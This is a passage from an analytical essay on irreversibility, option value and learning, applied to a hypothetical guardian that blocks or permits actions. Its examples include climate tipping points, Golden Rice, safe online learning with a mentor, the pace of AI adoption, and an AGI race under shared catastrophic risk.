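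If an action can be undone at a cost, expecting to learn more can turn even a single yes-or-no ruling from a block into a permission. This can't happen in the 1974 model, because permission there is final. Suppose the action in the running example is as likely to be bad as good, yields 15 at once, and costs 20 to undo. If the guardian will learn nothing, permitting is worth −5 whether or not the guardian later undoes the action, because keeping it loses 20 on average and undoing it costs 20. The guardian should therefore block. If it will learn the truth, blocking is worth 30 and permitting is worth 35, because the guardian can collect the 15 now and pay the 20 only if the news is bad.

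However, the guardian should go back to blocking the action if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that nobody can undo it.

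## Learning only by acting, and limits found too late

In every example so far where new information was coming, it arrived whether or not the guardian blocked the action. Pindyck's firm likewise learns next year's widget price without building a factory. Other information comes only from acting. A company can study a promising drug for years, but it must run the trials to learn whether the drug will pass them.

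Suppose the only way to learn whether the action in the running example is good or bad is to carry it out. Blocking it is then worth only 12, as it is whenever waiting brings no new information, while permitting it is still worth 32. The guardian should therefore permit the action, even though it is irreversible and could do as much harm as before.

### Independent and dependent learning

Economists took up this case while disputing whether quasi-option value can be negative. Freeman argued in 1984 that it can. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land. In the running example, quasi-option value stays at 30 even when a high immediate yield makes blocking the worse choice.

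Freeman also considered land whose value people can discover only by developing some of it. Here Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him that the case for some development is stronger, and thought it needed no algebra to see this. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann called this kind of learning dependent. Learning is independent if the information comes from somewhere else, even if somebody has to pay for the research or a plan to develop the land prompts it.

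How much this matters depends on two questions of fact. One is whether people can learn only by developing. An oil company off the California coast may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds enough oil to be worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann thought few of the cases to which economists had applied quasi-option value were like this. In most of those cases, the main uncertainty was about environmental damage or the benefits of preservation, which scientists can study without any development.

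A guardian would face both kinds of uncertainty. Philosophers can ask whether untouched planets have value of their own without anyone settling one, but they are much less likely to work out from Earth whether people would live well there.

The other question is how much development it takes to learn.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the guardian can permit one-tenth of the action, and that this pilot reveals whether the whole action is good or bad. The pilot yields 2 at once. If the action is good, the pilot brings another 6 later, and the guardian permits the rest, which brings 54. If the action is bad, the pilot does harm worth 10 and the guardian blocks the rest. The plan is worth

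2 + 0.7 × (6 + 54) − 0.3 × 10 = 41

This is 9 more than permitting everything at once, and only 1 less than blocking would be worth if the news came anyway.

Freeman assumed that any development at all reveals everything, which would make the smallest possible pilot the best one. Fisher and Hanemann objected that the right amount of development depends on how quickly more of it stops adding information, and may lie between a token amount and full development.

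In the running example, suppose each tenth of the action has some chance of revealing the truth, independently of the other tenths. If the pilot reveals nothing, the guardian keeps the same beliefs and later permits the rest, because the rest is still worth something on average.

| Chance that each tenth reveals the truth | Best share to permit now | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One-tenth | 41.0 |
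| 90% | Two-tenths | 39.8 |
| 50% | Four-tenths | 36.9 |
| 20% | Seven-tenths | 33.1 |
| 10% | Everything | 32.0 |

An uninformative pilot has to be so large that it hardly limits the harm. In the bottom row, the guardian does best without a pilot.

A pilot can also expand in stages. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) study an investor who can put money into a project gradually but can never take it out. The project is either good or bad, and the more she has invested, the clearer the evidence she receives. Under some conditions on how fast the evidence improves, she should invest more each time her confidence in the project reaches a new high, and stop adding money and watch after bad news. A guardian could likewise raise the permitted scale of an action only when the case for it is stronger than ever before.

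### Projects that reveal their value as they proceed

Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman had reached a similar conclusion about research and exploration in 1981. When each stage of a project provides information and the firm can stop at any stage, it may be right to begin a project that would lose money on average if the firm had to complete it. Suppose that testing a drug costs 5, that one drug in five works, and that a working drug costs another 50 to bring to market and then earns 90. A firm that had to commit to both stages would expect to lose 37, but one that can stop after a failed test expects to gain 3.

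Pindyck built a model in 1993 that combines this kind of uncertainty with the ordinary kind. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use it to explain why companies keep spending on research in recessions. A firm will receive a known payoff V when it finishes a project. The amount it still expects to spend, C, changes as follows:

dC = −I dt + σ[β√(I·C) dz + (1 − β)C dw]

I is the firm's rate of spending, and σ measures how uncertain the cost is. The shocks dz are what the firm discovers by doing the work, so they are zero if it spends nothing. The shocks dw, such as changes in wages or the price of materials, happen whether or not it spends. β is the share of the uncertainty that only work can resolve. The firm should spend at the maximum rate while C is below some threshold and pause if C rises above it.

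If β is zero, greater uncertainty lowers the threshold, because the firm can pause and hope that costs fall by themselves. This is the usual reason to wait. If β is 1, pausing freezes the cost where it is, and greater uncertainty raises the threshold. Without discounting, the threshold is

C* = (1 + σ²/2)V

With a payoff of $10 million and a σ of 40 percent, the firm should start even if it expects to spend $10.8 million, because the work may turn out to be easier than expected and the firm can stop if it turns out to be harder. Discounting lowers this threshold to well below the payoff, but more uncertainty still raises the threshold when β is high.

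Uncertainty tends to rise in recessions, so this would help explain why American research spending follows the business cycle less closely than other investment. In Crouzet and Eberly's quarterly data for the private sector, the correlation with the cycle is 0.45 for research and development and 0.73 for equipment and buildings. The evidence is indirect, and they note that other economists explain the steadiness of research differently, for instance by the cost of changing its scale.

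A firm that abandons a drug loses only what it spent on the trials. The same reasoning supports a guardian's pilot only if stopping it would also limit the loss.

### When a small step does all the harm

The pilot was worth 41 because a tenth of the action could do only a tenth of the harm. This assumption is reasonable for clearing land, but not for releasing an organism that spreads by itself. If a tenth of the organisms can do as much damage as all of them, a smaller release reduces the benefit without reducing the possible harm.

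Let t be the chance that the pilot triggers the whole loss of 100, instead of a loss of 10, if the action is bad. The pilot is then worth 41 − 27t. If t is above one-third, the guardian would do better to permit the whole action at once, because the pilot carries much of the same risk for a tenth of the immediate benefit.

The margin is much narrower for worse harms. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, permitting everything is worse than blocking the action forever, which is worth zero. A contained pilot is worth 14, so a guardian that can learn only from the action should run the pilot rather than block permanently. But if the harm has a chance t of spreading beyond the pilot, the pilot's value falls to 14 − 270t, and a chance of about 5 percent is enough to rule it out. If the bad outcome is worth −10,000, even a perfectly contained pilot has to be smaller than about 1.4 percent of the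 action.

The case for a pilot therefore depends on evidence about containment, which the guardian needs before the pilot starts. It can sometimes get that evidence without running the pilot. For example, biologists can make an organism unable to breed and check this in a sealed laboratory. But for a first launch to another star, the guardian would have to predict what the settlers' descendants would do.

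### Thresholds that people find by crossing them

A series of small steps can also go well until one of them crosses a limit that nobody could see. Climate economists have studied this problem most closely, because warming may trigger abrupt changes at temperatures that scientists can't identify in advance.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch your step*, model a policymaker who learns about such a threshold by watching how the climate responds each year. Their earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), sets out the mechanism in detail. The policymaker believes that the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest so far, T, and an upper limit, T̄. If the temperature is about to rise to T′, the chance of crossing the threshold is

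h = (T′ − T)/(T̄ − T)

When the temperature rises and nothing happens, she knows the range she has passed through is safe. But the threshold must be in the smaller remaining range, so the next step is more dangerous than the last. In the main version of the model, T̄ is 4.27°C above the temperature of 1900 and the expected threshold in 2005 is 2.5°C, which together imply a starting point of about 0.7°C. From there, warming by another tenth of a degree has a 2.8 percent chance of crossing the threshold. At 2°C the chance is 4.4 percent, and at 3°C it is 7.9 percent.

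So a record of safe steps is not a reason to relax in this model. It would be if the policymaker thought there might be no threshold, and Lemoine and Traeger note that their upper limit can represent this possibility. The best warming path without a threshold peaks at about 3.3°C, so any probability of a threshold above that temperature works like a chance that she will never meet one.

Crossing the threshold changes the climate permanently. In some runs of the model, it makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and in others, forests, soils and oceans absorb less of the gas. Lemoine and Traeger find two reasons to cut emissions before the threshold is crossed. An extra ton makes a crossing more likely, and it may also do more damage after a crossing than before one.

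In the 2012 paper, the best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide to between $13.50 and $14 with the most severe changes, and peak warming falls from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C. In the 2014 article, peak warming also falls by up to half a degree, and the possibility of tipping raises the best tax more strongly as time passes.

The policymaker responds less strongly than the word "irreversible" might suggest. With the beliefs in the main version, warming of 3.3°C has about a 73 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and warming of 2.8°C has about a 58 percent chance. She accepts these odds because a crossing makes the future warmer and more expensive but leaves much that is still worth managing. They would be much harder to justify if a crossing ended everything of value.

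### Limits that nobody sees

In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a policymaker who, unlike Lemoine and Traeger's, doesn't know when she has crossed the threshold. She benefits from an activity whose effects accumulate, as carbon dioxide does. Once the total passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe that would end all benefits could happen at any time. She can observe only that it hasn't happened yet.

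Three things influence how active she should be:

- While the tipping point may still be ahead, she has a reason to hold back, because crossing it would raise the risk permanently.
- Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, which gives her more reason to hold back. Guillouet and Martimort call this pseudo-learning, since she has learned only from having survived.
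- When the total gets close to the highest level at which the tipping point could be, she has almost certainly passed it. Caution has little left to protect, so she can become more active again.

Their numerical example compares two policymakers, each of whom would choose an activity level of 2 if she ignored the future. One knows that the tipping point is at a total of 10. She starts at 0.59 and slows to 0.20 as she approaches it. She passes it after about 25 units of time, then moves to 2 because restraint no longer achieves anything.

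The other policymaker thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she passed the tipping point before she began, and a 10 percent chance that it is at 10. She starts at 1.85. If she had passed it, a catastrophe would probably come soon, so the 90 percent falls quickly as she survives, to 31 percent after three units of time and 6 percent after five. By then she is more careful than the policymaker who knew where the tipping point was.

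This advice is awkward because a guardian should then be most permissive when it fears that the damage is already done. An official who wanted to permit something could always claim that it was too late to worry. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), Guillouet and Martimort consider officials who know the current total but hold biased beliefs. A constitution can't specify the right policy for every situation, so it has to leave the decision to these officials. Capping what they may do early on can improve welfare, even though an unbiased official would need no cap. Guillouet and Martimort see this as a justification for the precautionary principle as a second-best rule.

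An earlier discussion paper by Martimort and Guillouet adds that such a restriction is best when an early crossing is unlikely, because decision-makers would otherwise increase their activity too quickly. They also modelled people who can't observe what others did before them. A 2024 version of their paper *Acting in the Darkness* concludes that these people will be too cautious, but this does little harm to welfare.

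Sometimes a crossed limit can be detected, but not reliably. Tankov (2025) models a society that dislikes cutting emissions before a tipping point and receives noisy evidence about whether it has crossed one. The best policy alternates between strong and weak measures as the perceived danger rises and falls. A guardian in this position would look inconsistent even if each of its rulings was right on the evidence it had.

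### A learner that can ask for help

Computer scientists face an abstract version of the same problem when they design AI systems that learn from experience. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try essentially every kind of behavior and see what happens. This works in a game the system can restart, but not in a world where some mistakes are permanent and the system doesn't know which ones.

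Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor, whom it can ask what to do only a limited number of times. In each round, the learner chooses what to do, and its payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. It tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Small risks compound, so a learner that is 99.9 percent safe in every round has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of getting through 10,000.

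Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's decisions could follow any pattern at all, even a thousand answers would not help the learner predict what the mentor would do in the next situation.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class of rules that a learner could pick up from a stream of examples if mistakes were harmless. Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues provide an algorithm that asks for help at a rate approaching zero as the number of rounds grows. Its regret, meaning how far it falls short of what the mentor would have achieved, also approaches zero. So if a learner could master a task without any danger of catastrophe, it can also master it with that danger, provided it can ask for help.

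In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to settings with infinitely many possible situations, where each action changes the learner's next situation, sometimes permanently. The learner can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Under standard assumptions about learning from a stream of examples, its total regret and total number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so it needs help less and less often. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment that it can't reset.

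These results concern what is possible in the long run, and in them the learner is judged against its mentor. A mentor who would fail to avoid a catastrophe can't protect the learner from it.

This limitation is serious for a guardian of the long reflection, which could mentor everyone else but would need its own mentor for actions nobody has ever taken. Similarity to past actions might help with some of these. For example, people can partly predict the effects of releasing a new organism from what they know about invasive species. For actions that resemble nothing in the past, the guardian's situation would be closer to the one in the negative result, and the counterpart of constantly asking the mentor would be to block every such action until someone could vouch for it.

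### Two views of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how quickly society should adopt a powerful and possibly dangerous technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting it slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back.

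A sector should switch once the extra output from switching now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives at that moment, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the size of the loss. The guardian similarly compares the loss from delay with the avoidable loss, but here the comparison is repeated at every moment and for every sector.

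In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average and does annual damage of one to five times the sector's output. Half of the sectors that adopt the new technology can't go back to the old one. On these figures, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and about 3 percent after 40. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

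With growth of 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for slower adoption, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The 2024 published version limits the claim about faster growth to cases where the damage is large.

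Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster. The second policy closely resembles a guardian's block with an expiry date.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally favored because it reveals harms sooner and lets people respond. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. A summary from the journal that published the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and worker replacement as harms that are hard to assess without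 releasing the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume independent learning, while Gans considers dependent learning. The running example can produce both conclusions. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −1,000 and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can undo the action. Permitting the action is worth 32. If learning is independent, the guardian will learn the truth while it waits, so blocking is worth 42 and the guardian should block. If learning is dependent, only the action can reveal the truth, so blocking is worth nothing and the guardian should permit. The chance of irreversibility above which the guardian should block is still 6.7 percent with independent learning, but it rises to about 21 percent with dependent learning.

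Acemoglu and Lensman explicitly assume that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector or every sector has adopted the technology. They defend this mainly as a simplification, adding that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. That is plausible when a few sectors are already using it, but much less so when none are. They also say that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the danger, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

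Education supports both sides. Gans counts disruption to schools among the harms that show up only in use. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that once schools rely on language models, nobody will be able to remove them, even if it becomes clear that students are learning less. Both could easily be right, in which case neither waiting nor general release is attractive.

A pilot is the obvious compromise. With the figures above, permitting a tenth of the action is worth 41 if it reveals the truth and the harm shrinks in proportion. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Trying a language model in a few schools would be such an experiment, provided that those schools can stop using it. A pilot would be a poor test of misinformation, which may do little harm until it is widespread, and a dangerous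 test of any system that could spread beyond the people testing it.

### Would a long reflection stop its own experiments?

The long reflection seems to need independent learning. If people can discover what is valuable by thinking and arguing, they lose no information by putting off irreversible choices. Critics doubt this and fear that a society that kept itself from changing in order to think would think worse.

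They mainly argue that contact with the physical world exposes mistakes in reasoning. An engineer whose theory is wrong builds a bridge that falls down, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. A philosopher who is wrong may lose nothing more than an argument, and may even win it. If growth and competition stopped for centuries, the beliefs that spread might be those that are pleasant to hold or useful for showing loyalty. Without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they might use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

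The critics have little direct evidence for this. They cite Japan's long isolation, which they believe produced no great advance, but one country that closed its borders for political reasons is weak evidence about a worldwide effort to work out what matters. Their general point is still good. If beliefs about how to live depend partly on trying different ways of living, some moral learning is dependent learning, and a society that tried nothing new would be in the position of the guardian whose block was worth only 12.

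The best reply is that a guardian with power only over irreversible actions doesn't have to stop trade, engineering, scientific research or new kinds of community, as long as people can abandon them if they go badly. MacAskill wants more cultural and intellectual diversity during the long reflection. He also wants fairly free migration, because people's decisions to move are some evidence about which societies are better.

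Migration is imperfect evidence, because a society may be pleasant by living off its neighbors, or by raising few children and relying on newcomers from places that raise more. MacAskill has suggested that the world might need to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. Such a limit could keep people out of the societies they prefer. But these problems come from particular ways of running the experiments, which a guardian that only blocks irreversible actions would not itself impose.

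Reversible experiments may be unable to answer some questions, such as what it would be like to live in a civilization spread across thousands of stars. A single distant settlement that could not expand without permission might provide part of the answer, if the guardian could be sure of containing it. People would learn nothing about the rest by waiting, so the guardian could not justify a block by saying that they would know more later. It would have to argue that, given what people already know, the possible loss outweighs the expected benefit.

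## What blocking costs

Blocking can itself have permanent effects. If a government orders power plants to install filters and the smoke turns out to be harmless, the money spent on them can't be recovered. If a research team breaks up while waiting for permission, there may be nobody left to do the research when permission comes. For the most part, the running example has counted only the 20 that the world gives up while the guardian waits, which often understates the loss.

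### Sunk costs against lasting damage

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, asks when a society should pay to end emissions of a pollutant that builds up. The policy costs $2 billion that society can never recover, which is a reason to wait. But pollution released in the meantime lasts for decades, so acting early brings what he calls a sunk benefit.

In his example, polluters emit 300,000 tons a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The discount rate is 4 percent.

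Ending emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so the policy has an NPV of $0.5 billion. Society does better by $87 million, however, if it waits ten years and adopts the policy only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected policy costs, because society pays later or not at all, but it adds $1.24 billion of damage. About two-thirds of that comes from the ten extra years of pollution, and the rest from continuing to pollute if the damage turns out to be low.

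The table shows how the answer changes with Pindyck's assumptions.

| Case | Policy cost saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1 percent a year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |
| Both changes | $1.33 billion | $0.99 billion | Wait |
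| Basic example, but society can recover 90 percent of the cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |

Longer-lasting pollution favors acting now, and greater uncertainty favors waiting. When Pindyck makes both changes, uncertainty wins.

Greater uncertainty favors waiting because a society that has already paid for the policy will regret it if the damage turns out to be low, and will regret it more if the damage is zero. If the damage turns out to be high, society will want the policy whether it acted at once or waited. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It is Bernanke's bad news principle applied to a policy, since news of low damage is good for society but bad for anyone who has just paid to prevent the damage.

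The last row matters most for a guardian. If society can drop the policy after ten years and recover more than about three-quarters of its cost, it should adopt the policy at once. A block that people can lift cheaply is much easier to justify than one that makes them scrap equipment or dismiss staff.

Pindyck also considers a case where society chooses how far to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. Waiting is better by $68 million if the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, but acting now is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000. So some cheap restrictions may be worth imposing immediately even when it is better to delay a full block.

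The second row is weaker evidence about irreversibility than it looks, because slower decay also doubles the policy's ordinary NPV, from $0.5 billion to $1 billion, as each ton does damage for longer. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, separates the two effects with a model in which society can act at any time. The policy should begin when its expected benefits exceed its cost by a multiple that depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the damage per ton. With no trend, a 4 percent discount rate and 20 percent volatility, his formula gives a multiple of 2, the same as the baseline trigger for a firm's investment. The decay rate affects the size of the benefits but not the multiple. Longer-lasting damage therefore increases the benefit of acting, while the policy's sunk cost is an additional reason to wait.

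### Which irreversibility matters for the climate

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the same conflict when society expects to learn more over time. Society may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be wasted.

Emissions are irreversible in his approach because they cannot fall below zero. This limit matters only if the news might be so bad that society would want to take gas out of the air faster than natural processes do. If society would want only to cut emissions to some level above zero, the limit does not constrain it, even though the gas lasts a long time.

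Kolstad tested this in a model of the climate and the economy in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) reports that the limit never took effect in his simulations. The buildup of gas therefore gave no extra reason for early cuts, while the sunk cost of pollution control gave a small reason against them. Kolstad also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave the economy more flexible.

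In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), Narain and Fisher reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that Kolstad treated the risk of catastrophe as beyond human control. In their model, a larger stock of greenhouse gas makes a catastrophe more likely, so cutting emissions also reduces that risk. This strengthened the case for early cuts and weakened the effect of sunk costs. But Pommeret and Prieur report that in a 2003 paper the same two economists agreed with Kolstad that irreversibility called for weaker controls.

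Pommeret and Prieur themselves disagree with that conclusion. They doubt Kolstad's assumption that a firm with long-lasting control equipment can't raise its emissions, since it could produce more. In their model, if the policy is cheap, the prospect of adopting it later makes it reasonable to pollute more now, but if it is expensive, society can rely on it less and should pollute less. With the figures they consider realistic, the best level of pollution is lower than it would be without any irreversibility. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, add that the decision depends on the type of uncertainty as well as its size.

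Economists have therefore not settled which effect is larger, even for a problem they have studied for decades. A guardian can still use Kolstad's test. Before blocking an action because its effects will last, the guardian should ask whether anyone would later want to undo those effects as well as stop the action. If stopping would be enough, the permanence of the effects is a weaker reason to block it.

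### When a block closes the opportunity

Viscusi's work on policies that people may be unable to expand later suggests that a blocked action might never be possible again. Let w be the probability that blocking permanently removes the opportunity.

In the running example, as before, a w above about 24 percent is enough to justify permitting even an action that is certainly irreversible.

If the guardian is also unsure whether the action is irreversible, the rule for blocking becomes

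p × avoidable loss > cost of delay + w × value of choosing later

The value of choosing later is 42 in the running example. The table shows how the blocking threshold changes with w and with the size of the possible harm.

| Chance that blocking closes the opportunity (w) | Threshold if the bad outcome is −100 | Threshold if the bad outcome is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 81% | 8.1% |
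| 20% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 50% | None: always permit | 14% |
| 100% | None: always permit | 21% |

Whether the chance to act will expire is decisive in the middle column but matters much less in the last one. If the worst outcome is bad enough, permitting a certainly irreversible action is worse than giving it up forever, so the guardian should block it even if the chance will never return.

The relevant w is the chance of losing an action that would have turned out well, since losing a bad one does no harm. A guardian should therefore ask whether the best projects would survive a delay. A project with patient owners and a continuing use might survive, but one that depends on a few people or a brief political agreement might not.

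The problem gets worse the longer a block lasts. If an opportunity has a 1 percent chance of closing each year, the total chance passes 24 percent after about 27 years. For the total to stay under 24 percent over 10,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 37,000. Few human institutions have shown that kind of reliability. A very long reflection would need ways to preserve skills, records and materials for projects it might eventually approve, and preserving them would add to the cost of the block.

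Blocks also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Pindyck notes that environmental policies have large political sunk costs, because it is hard to adopt a new policy or change an old one. If officials would keep a block in place after favorable news, the effect on the project is the same as if the window had closed. The guardian in the running example can expect 42 only if it would lift the block after such news.

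### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill children. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) tried to estimate the cost of the delay in approving the rice. They described it as available since early 2000 and noted that no country had introduced it.

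Wesseler and Zilberman ran the real-options calculation in reverse. The usual calculation starts with the costs and benefits and finds the best time to act. They started with the fact that India had not acted, and asked how large the government must have thought the costs were for waiting to make sense. Their model allows for irreversibility, uncertainty about those perceived costs, and new information.

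"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the perceived costs of approving Golden Rice in India must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade to explain the delay. It also estimates that India lost about 1.4 million life years to the delay over the same period.

The $199 million is an estimate of how much harm an official would have had to expect from the rice to justify waiting, not of the harm it would actually have done. Wesseler and Zilberman read it as a measure of the opposition's influence, but the official might instead have been slow, badly informed or afraid of criticism, in which case the delay wasn't based on any calculation. The life years are an estimate of real losses, but they depend on how many people would have eaten the rice and how much it would have helped them.

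The main dispute is about whether the rice was ready. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems had mostly held up Golden Rice, since the new varieties had performed poorly in Philippine field trials. If they are right, many of the lost years were not due to regulation, because farmers would have had no good seed to plant even without regulation. In *Golden Rice* (2017), a reply to concerns about their results, Wesseler and Zilberman maintained their main conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars.

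A guardian would have the same difficulty assessing its own record. The loss from a block is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. Wesseler and Zilberman can't observe the children whom earlier approval would have saved, just as a regulator can't observe the accidents that a delay prevented. The guardian should at least estimate the losses before it decides, instead of treating the delay as harmless because nobody can identify the victims.

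### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the largest claim of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that a civilization spread across the local supercluster of galaxies could support an enormous population with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. Assuming ordinary biological humans, he conservatively estimated that every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for a hundred trillion lives.

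Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even for someone who thinks that the value of the future is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. For such a person, the lives lost to delay seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny share of what extinction would. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

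If the future could last a billion years at a steady value, 1 percent of it is 10 million years. A long reflection of 10,000 years would use up 0.001 percent of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing the future by more than 0.001 percentage points.

This supports MacAskill's remark that such a delay would be trivial, but only if the delay is safe. Suppose that staying on one planet to reflect adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. Over 10,000 years that adds up to about a 1 percent chance, and the expected loss is a thousand times the value of the lost time. The risk that the opportunity is lost therefore matters far more than the length of the delay. Bostrom's argument is also for safety, so it doesn't support a block that improves people's knowledge without making a disaster less likely.

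The cost of delay depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people who already exist, since most of them would die during a long delay. The argument also does not discount the distant future. At any ordinary discount rate, nearly all of the billion years would have negligible weight, and the conclusion would depend on the next few decades.

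### Rivals who will not wait

So far the owner of an opportunity has been free to wait. The risk that a rival will take the opportunity makes waiting less valuable, much as the risk that it will expire does. Suppose a company could carry out the action in the running example and would receive all its gains and losses. With no rivals, it would wait, because waiting is worth 42 and acting now is worth 32. If there is more than a 24 percent chance that a rival will act first and leave the company with nothing, it should act now.

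Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) works out the general effect for firms that can each add capacity to the same industry. A firm that waits may see its rivals expand first and drive down the price. As the number of firms grows, the value of waiting shrinks, and firms invest when NPV is close to zero. With many rivals, a firm that would otherwise have waited for a project to be worth twice its cost may therefore invest soon after the project breaks even.

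Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that if a research project is risky enough, two competitors may both hold back, each watching the other. This restraint depends on the loser losing only what it spent. Tan examines what happens when one side's failure would ruin both in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

Tan's subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to perform every human cognitive task. Two players can each pay I to deploy a system worth V. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each player suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The payoffs are

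Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player would rather lead than follow once the first line exceeds the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out. The players therefore start to race when V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large the catastrophe would be.

The table applies Tan's formulas to invented figures, with a cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety and nothing for second place.

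| Loss to each player from a catastrophe | Value at which players race | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which deployment benefits the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". Inside it, a player deploys the system even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys instead. The gap grows with the size of the catastrophe. A leader that waited until it expected to break even would still deploy too early, because it would ignore the other player's losses.

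The race gets worse when players trust their own caution more than their rivals'. If a player in the second row thinks its system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the lowest value at which it races falls from 12.5 to zero. With a loss of 1,000, it would deploy a worthless system to prevent the rival from going first. Both players may believe their own system is the safer one. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it changed the payoffs, and could even speed it up.

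The weak point is the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends it by saying the race has already begun, so a rival will accelerate by default. The running example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the company again receives all the gains if it acts first, and suffers the full harm whoever acts. Its rival would act immediately, without learning anything.

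| Value of the bad outcome | Company's payoff from acting now | Chance of a rival acting above which the company should act |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 32 | 14% |
| −1,000 | −238 | 82% |
| −10,000 | −2,938 | 98% |

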